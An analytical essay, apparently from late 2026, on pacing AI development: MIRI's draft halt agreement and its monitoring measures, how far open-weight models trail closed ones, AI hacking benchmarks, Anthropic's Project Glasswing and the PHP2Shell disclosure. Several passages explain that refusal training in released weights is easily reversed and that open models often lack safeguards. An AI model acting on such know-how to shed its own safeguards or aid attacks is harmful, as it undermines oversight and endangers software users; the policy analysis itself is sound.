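Buterin fears, among other things, a body able to enforce such rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that governments could abuse powers to monitor training and track researchers, but argues that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight.

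The comparison is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks one developer will reach it well ahead of the rest. It is less persuasive to people who expect many developers to stay roughly level. They would see the agreement as replacing a competitive industry with a system run by two governments, each with a veto, and with no higher authority to stop either from abusing its powers at home.

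The research ban would largely determine how intrusive the system became. Scher lists 28 measures that could help show whether countries were complying. Some are mild or familiar. The US government has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and its securities regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Others include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detector tests for researchers, and sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Scher notes that some measures may prove undesirable, and that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening.

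The number of people affected could range from the few thousand who work on frontier AI, to the roughly 70,000 who attend the main AI conferences, to the millions or tens of millions who, by MIRI's estimate, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft would also forbid people to publish or teach prohibited research. It cites as a precedent American law on nuclear secrets, under which information can be secret from the moment a private citizen discovers it. Courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

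Another of its precedents is the export rules that restricted cryptography. It is an awkward one because those rules collapsed once cryptography became commercially valuable, as AI research already is.

Better technology could make some of the monitoring less intrusive. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could let governments check each other's compliance without seeing state or company secrets. MIRI's researchers have built software that detects training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading the data on it. They have also shown that an inspector can reproduce a model's output exactly, which makes it harder to disguise forbidden work as ordinary use. These results are early, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that engineers have hardly examined most of the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals. The draft assumes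 that chips able to withstand tampering by a government are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access.

If research restrictions failed, governments would have to choose between giving up the halt and monitoring ever smaller machines. The risk of authoritarian abuse is therefore greatest when a halt is failing, because officials then have the most reason to demand new powers. An agreement could set in advance the smallest computer inspectors may monitor, and end the halt if monitoring down to that size is no longer enough. MIRI's draft sets a starting limit of 16 H100s but allows officials to lower it.

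### The missing political will

MIRI wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. It points out that people say the same of many policies, and that it is true "right up until it suddenly isn't." It suggests that a crisis or a surge of public support could change this.

In the meantime, it proposes smaller steps, each of which would be useful even if the next were never taken. The two governments might begin by promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication between officials and tell each other about large training runs. They would test inspection methods together before agreeing to binding limits.

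A weakness in this reply is how much MIRI expects political will to achieve once it exists. Its researchers are optimistic about verification because they assume that frightened leaders would accept very intrusive inspections and spend billions of dollars to improve them. The American and Chinese governments would both have to be frightened at the same time and stay that way through changes of leadership, possibly for decades. One critic asked what superpower would give so much power to an institution that might never give it back, and whether American officials would see a Chinese proposal as a trick to slow them down.

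MIRI answered that a country refusing to join would lose access to chips or risk having its AI projects disrupted. That gives most countries a strong reason to join, but it gives the United States a much weaker one, because the chip restrictions would depend on American cooperation. The two founding members would have to join because they were convinced of the danger itself.

Another proposal, posted by eva b, tries to avoid this problem by starting with middle powers, countries that have no prospect of winning a race to superintelligence and much to lose from one. They would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside their coalition until those countries joined a system of checks like MIRI's. The plan doesn't need the superpowers to agree at the start, but it would need countries such as the Netherlands to use their position in the chip industry against much stronger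 allies.

Some supporters of pacing think a ban on AI research would also slow the work of making AI safe, since researchers learn more from experiments on capable models and can use those models as assistants. MIRI considers it reckless to rely on AI for safety research, because an AI able to solve the hardest safety problems might already be too dangerous to trust. The disagreement matters because a halt that produced little safety research would have to last longer, leaving more time for better algorithms to weaken it.

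### What governments lose by waiting

MIRI acknowledges that its plan gets harder to carry out every year. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could undo each one. He rates four as reversible, and three of those are political: company lobbying, countries' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of enforcement. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new kinds of AI that need less compute to train, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of an AI that can operate on its own. Waiting for the politics to improve therefore gives these nearly irreversible developments time to happen.

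The draft does little about models that people have already released. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with public weights. MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using these models, and proposes only to stop large modifications by capping further training at 10^23 FLOP. That cap would be difficult to enforce, because a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft doesn't require anyone to monitor, could reach it in about ten weeks. MIRI admits that governments probably couldn't reliably detect clusters that small.

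An agreement also cannot make people forget algorithms they already know. The list of approved methods would include all the major ones in use when the halt began, so a later start would allow better models under the same compute limit. MIRI calls its choice of a 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods known at the time, and compares the choice to braking in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead.

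The gamble allowed for a delay of one to two years, and one year has now passed. At 3× a year, a run at the limit in November 2026 could match a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP from a year earlier, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's. At 60×, it could match a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, larger than the runs behind all but a few of the models that existed when MIRI wrote the draft. Both are smaller than the largest runs of 2025, so by this measure the limit was not yet obsolete. At 60×, it would become obsolete by about mid-2027, before the two years are up.

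Models that can do AI research may be a more pressing problem. The draft lets people run existing models freely because MIRI did not consider them dangerous enough to need control. Barnett still held that view in August 2026. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. In November 2025, MIRI mentioned anecdotal evidence that AI was significantly speeding up work inside the leading companies, and AI has taken on more of that work since. A government could reasonably decide that the strongest models of 2026 already meet Barnett's definition.

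If they do, limits on training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor what people use AI for, including on clusters of only a few chips, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Governments could still try to monitor the use of a model that exists only on a company's servers, by controlling those servers and guarding the weights. They couldn't do this for an open-weight model of the same ability.

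## 2025 to 2026: fast followers and open-weight models

Toner's adaptation buffer ends when a capability becomes widely available, and publishing the weights of a model with that capability is the surest way to end it. Several groups have measured how long the best open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Their estimates since late 2025 range from about two to ten months.

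### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. For each major open model, the lag runs from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index of ability to the day the open model's weights became public. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

Progress after that was uneven. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model and still behind the leading American models.

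Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, 95 days behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a bigger commercial threat than R1 was, because nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

Three months later, on October 23, Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a 3-trillion-parameter model made by giving Kimi K3 more post-training. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. No earlier model with open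 or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top.

When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the lag on Raschka's measure was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open model since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

### Estimates from cybersecurity tests

General indexes are a poor measure of any particular danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking ability separately since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models of four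 months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI warned that this might not last. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and it could not tell from its results how soon open models would match them.

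*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and records how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, though it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

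No open model had reached the leaders' level on these tests by July, so the lag for that level was still growing, but the scores can't be converted into a lag in months. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

By October the best open model for hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

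### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions were public but 8 to 10 months where they were private, probably because some developers of open models train on the public questions or very similar ones. The lag on real work may be longer still, because large companies get more feedback from paying customers. But private tests can overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models on other companies' servers, where a faulty setup can lower the score.

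Open-weight models can lag less in hacking than they do overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to one from six months earlier (December 2025) and similar in hacking to one from four months earlier (February 2026). The longer hacking lag that Barry found in October may partly reflect April's jump among the closed models.

The estimates also measure the lag at different times. The lag is shortest on the day a new open model appears, then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one. An average taken over several months, such as the four-month lag that Epoch AI reported for general ability in May 2026, will be longer than the shortest lag in that period.

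All these figures also measure only lags that have already ended, but someone preparing a defense wants to know when an open model will match today's best closed one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and the best open model scored 337, and nobody can yet say how long that gap will last. If the hardest levels take longest to match, estimates based on past lags will be too short.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
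|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and in hacking | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Turning known flaws into attacks | 32.2% against 76.2%; no figure in months |
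| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 9 public and 8 private benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (64 when the weights came out) |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it was shrinking for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since. Cloutier and colleagues think the lag moves in cycles, which could reconcile such findings. One company finds a new approach, such as step-by-step reasoning, and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and copy it. A study that starts just after a jump will show the lag shrinking, while one that starts when followers have just caught up will show it growing. They also found that open models took half as long to catch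 up in each new cycle as in the one before, though that trend rests on only three cycles.

### How much time defenders get

If a defense takes 18 months to deploy and work on it starts when a closed model first shows the dangerous ability, an open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months leaves society exposed for 11 to 14 months. Starting earlier would help, which is why Toner wants better forecasts. Raschka notes that a developer may have had the ability privately for some time before releasing the closed model. That helps defenders only if the developer tells them about it or lets them use it.

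A model with published weights can still be too large for a home computer. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 1.5 terabytes, roughly the memory of 19 H100 chips. A criminal group could rent those chips, but a lone attacker with a gaming computer would have to wait for a smaller model with the same ability, which gives defenders more time to prepare for that attacker. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such a model arrives up to a year after the ability first appears at the frontier.

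Once an open model has caught up, it may be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these at the task, but an attacker could run it against about 70 targets for the price of one attempt with either Anthropic model.

### How followers catch up

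A leader's new product shows followers that an approach works, and its behavior gives clues about how. Published papers supply more detail, although the leading American companies now keep most of their methods secret. Developers of open models also publish their work, so when one of them rediscovers a method, the others soon learn it.

Distillation saves computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that "industrial-scale" distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, closer than their chips would otherwise allow. The Decoder reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to distillation, and outsiders can seldom tell how much it contributed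 to a given model.

Chips limit how much a follower can do for itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Smuggling may add to China's share. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover.

Yet followers have needed far less computing power than the leaders. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.5 used a little over 1% as much training compute, though Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 "speculative", so the true share could be quite different. Kimi K2.5's training compute was still nearly six times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

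Followers can also improve a model without pre-training a new one. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot also used post-training to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. Rules triggered by large new training runs could miss upgrades like these.

The spread of AI through staff moves and theft is harder to measure. Engineers who change employers take what they know with them, including which experiments failed, and chip controls don't prevent this. Stolen weights would cut the lag to almost nothing, and a thief would have little reason to disclose the theft.

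### Whether followers need someone to follow

Several of these methods depend on a leader's work, so advocates of a halt can argue that a short lag is weak evidence against a halt. The lag measures how fast others can repeat what a leader has done, and after a halt leaders would produce nothing new for them to repeat.

The cycles that Cloutier and colleagues describe fit this argument, since each begins with a closed model from a frontier laboratory. Kimi K3's uneven abilities also fit it. Counting back 95 days from July 27, Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, gives April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 had thus caught up with April's models in general ability, but its score on ExploitBench was less than half the leaders' average. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so anyone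 who collected Claude's answers would have got many about programming and very few about attacks.

Other possible explanations are that Moonshot put little effort into hacking or needed a few more months. Testing a single model on one main benchmark isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 is evidence against dependence, at least on its face, because the company credits its own post-training and describes the model's hacking skills as "emergent". But the quoted announcement does not make clear where the training examples came from, and some could have been another model's answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence because it outscored the best models from OpenAI and Google on one index at its launch. That is hard to do by imitation alone, though a developer can combine what it learns from several models. Followers are also beginning to use their own models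 for research. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, mentions that Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture.

Followers gain a good deal from leaders, but nobody knows how fast they would advance alone, and the effect of a halt depends heavily on that speed. Suppose the leaders stop while a follower is three months behind. The follower reaches their level after three months and then has to advance on its own. If it then moves as fast as the leaders used to, it will be a year's progress beyond the stopped frontier 15 months after the halt began. At a quarter of that speed (an invented figure), it would take four years and three months.

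A halt that bound only some of the leaders would lose this advantage, since followers could keep learning from the rest. It would also gain less time than it once would have. On Raschka's measure, an American pause in December 2026 would gain closer to three months than the six that MIRI estimated in 2025. It would be clearer whether followers depend on leaders if one matched a closed model the public had never been able to use, or developed a new approach before any leader did.

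### Why safeguards do not survive release

The filters and bans that a company applies on its own servers do not come with the weights. The model's trained tendency to refuse is stored in the weights along with everything else it learned, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Training a model to refuse also tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place. AISI says refusal training is often easy for anyone with the weights to reverse.

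Testers have often found few effective safeguards to remove from open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American test. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A more robust approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, because an attacker would then have to supply it. Amodei mentions early research on "modular" training as a promising way to make open models safer. AISI thinks combining methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that no method guarantees safety.

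### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington as well as Silicon Valley, and reports spread that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open models. On July 24, 2026, technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August, 235 organizations had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

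The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues against prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. It adds that open models let many teams look for flaws, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

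Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models. Such a ban would not stop terrorists or criminals, he wrote, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and for that it makes no difference whether anyone publishes the weights. He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would lengthen the lag if they worked. (The next day he also signed a letter in favor of developing the means to pace AI.)

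The two sides disagree most directly about who gains from broad access. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to benefit more. In biology, for example, he fears a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American program that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production.

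The letter's claim is more plausible for software, where defenders can repair the flaws they find. The Decoder reports that in the same month, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's models. But defenders' need for good models does not by itself justify giving everyone the weights, because a developer could let defenders use a closed model first so that they benefit from the lag. Supporters of the letter can answer that a few companies would then decide who counts as a defender, and a small hospital or a foreign water company might wait a long time for access.

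Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that becomes more valuable when models are free, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei would have models tested before release and allow open weights only for those found to be harmless. He accepts that China would have to take part, and thinks its government might agree because a biological attack would threaten its people too. Without such an agreement, a developer outside the system could publish an untested model, and everyone else would have to deal with the consequences.

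## 2026: what defenders did with a head start in cybersecurity

By the time of that dispute, Anthropic had already tried giving defenders a closed model first. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It let selected organizations use the model to secure important software through a program called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Toner had recommended almost exactly this use of an adaptation buffer.

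According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's hacking skills came from its training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic had not trained it for security work. Before the launch, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and 99% of them still needed fixing. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

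### How large the jump was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use that flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) reviewed the public evidence on both skills.

The jump in AI's ability to build exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Skeptics had argued that the two models were equally good and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI replied that some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the models.

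The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. The number of serious flaws on record for 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. (Recognizing a flaw is still a long way from building an exploit for it.)

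The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. That is good news for defenders, and it fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a stronger search helps an attacker little once the defender has found nearly every flaw. But few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about attacks on the best-protected targets. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the biggest improvement in multi-stage simulated attacks. Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

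### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

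Organizations that control their own code could repair it quickly, even with weaker models. Business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source software was a harder case, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Before it reported a serious flaw to a project's maintainers, an outside security firm usually reproduced the flaw and judged how serious it was. Most reports of less serious flaws went to maintainers without that check. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

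Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because the program was only six weeks old and the average could hardly include flaws that take three months to fix.

Anthropic's public dashboard covers a longer period and includes flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

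| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate of patching, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived.

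Many of those reports were recent, and by convention maintainers get 90 days before a finder publishes the details. But the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 had all passed that limit by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to these older flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known fix in November. The real situation is somewhat better, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and decide that others don't need fixing. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.

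By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which had not reached a maintainer. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how quickly flaws are reported.

Outsiders have questioned the figures. In June the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it was strange so few flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked the records about five months into the program and reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated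 91.5% high or critical, compared with only 51.3% for the maintainers. If the maintainers are right, both the discoveries and the backlog are less alarming than they look.

### Nine weeks of exclusive access

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it would shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting the fixes installed. It expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which about 200 organizations had at the time.

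Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, on June 9, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against misuse. Exclusive access had lasted nine weeks, less time than a maintainer usually gets to fix a flaw.

Three days after the release, the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer. Nobody could have disabled the models this way if their weights had been published. By November, Anthropic was offering later Fable models to the public.

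If the safeguards worked, the adaptation buffer lasted longer than nine weeks. It would have ended between August and November if open-weight models trailed in hacking by their usual lag. Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench in July suggest a longer lag for the hardest tasks, so patches written over the summer probably came in time to help.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Finding and patching flaws one at a time never shows that none are left, but formal verification can, within limits. An engineer states exactly what a program must never do and writes a mathematical proof that it never does, and a computer checks each step of the proof. The proof can cover every input in a defined range, including those no one tested.

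Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared components from which programmers build larger programs. For some libraries, Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete the proofs.

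Each proof guarantees only the property it states. Claude proved that test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers programs that do one thing at a time, and it does not rule out other kinds of mistakes, such as letting in a user who gave the wrong password. An attacker could also go through a different component or trick an employee. And a proof protects only people who run the version Claude verified, so some users may still need to install an update.

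Even so, this is some of the best evidence for defensive acceleration from 2026. A proof stays valid when attackers get better models, as long as the code and the assumptions behind the proof don't change. If AI keeps making proofs easier to produce, defenders could remove whole classes of flaws instead of trying to find each flaw before attackers do.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs on more than 70% of websites. In 2024 an outside security audit found one of the two flaws later known as PHP2Shell. Nobody fixed it because each possible repair threatened to break existing websites, make them easier to overload, or force changes to many add-ons by other developers. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree which risk to take. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so work stalled and restarted for months (Greig,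 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, later called this "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

AI-assisted reviews changed that in 2026. The security firm Calif audited PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program, and reported both flaws on August 11. Calif had a working exploit that let an attacker run code on a server without a password. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws. The foundation immediately made the repair its top security priority.

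In the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a member of the foundation's security team, described the team's work beyond writing the patch. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider can run code on someone else's computer.) He explained that the project publishes source code, which others package for Debian, Red Hat and many other systems before it reaches a server. The team gave these distributors the patch early, on condition that they keep it secret until an agreed date. The team also helped adapt the patch for old versions of PHP and worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare so that they could block attacks on websites whose owners were slow to update.

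The flaw did not stay secret until the planned release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to October 17. Two days later, rumors appeared on social media, and Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit, which kept circulating after the company deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to October 21. More than six hours before that release, the software company Chainguard published its own patched version, from which attackers could work out the flaw. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) writes that Chainguard's chief executive said reports of exploits justified publishing early. Barnes found those reports unconvincing and thought the decision was wrong.

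On October 21, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed.

The disaster many people expected did not follow. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed on October 26 that attackers had exploited the flaws, but a day later Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that mass exploitation had apparently not happened. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract hackers, but of no real breaches. None of the publicly available exploits Sanabria had seen worked.

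On November 19, Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) that one of seven new patches closed a gap left by an October fix. Four days later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described another flaw that reopened the same attack path. Dusch had warned that the faulty pattern could occur in many places, and that missing one would mean another release.

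By December people were debating whether the alarm had been justified, a question Irei (2026) put to the industry in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The lack of mass attacks can't settle it, because we would expect the same result whether the danger was exaggerated or the response worked. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both preparation and luck. Sharing the patch early protected many of the largest hosting companies, and the flaws were unusually hard to exploit. Whittaker also infers from the attempts before October 21 that some skilled attackers had stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

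### Finding, fixing and installing

In both cases AI made finding flaws much faster, and people then took far longer to deal with them.

| Step | Open-source flaws in Anthropic's records | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 37,966 candidates in a year | One known since 2024; working exploit by August 2026 |
| Checking and reporting | 5,087 reported | Several firms confirmed them |
| Writing and releasing a patch | 629 patched | 71 days after Calif's report |
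| Installing the patch | Nobody has counted | Perhaps half of vulnerable systems never will |

Installation is probably the slowest step for software like PHP. The estimate in the last row comes from Cisco's security researchers, as Greig reports. Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions that the project no longer updates, though not all of these are necessarily vulnerable. Their operators have to replace the old version or find a patch that someone else has adapted for it, and they may not know they need to do either. A browser like Firefox is much easier to protect because it can update itself.

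For less prominent open-source projects, the delay comes earlier, while a flaw waits for someone to check it or write a patch. AI can help here too, and many Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. But the PHP team had been stuck on deciding which websites to risk breaking, and writing code faster does not settle that. Maintainers are also short of people. The PHP Foundation (2026) won a security grant in May, before the emergency, but Whittaker reports that the number of contributors has stayed about the same while bug reports have increased.

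### Who benefited from the head start

Saxe had argued that defenders would win in cybersecurity partly because they control the software under attack. Events in 2026 support this for organizations that do control it. Mozilla could find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to users. The PHP Foundation could find and fix a flaw but couldn't send the fix to users, and the owner of a forgotten server may not do any of these things.

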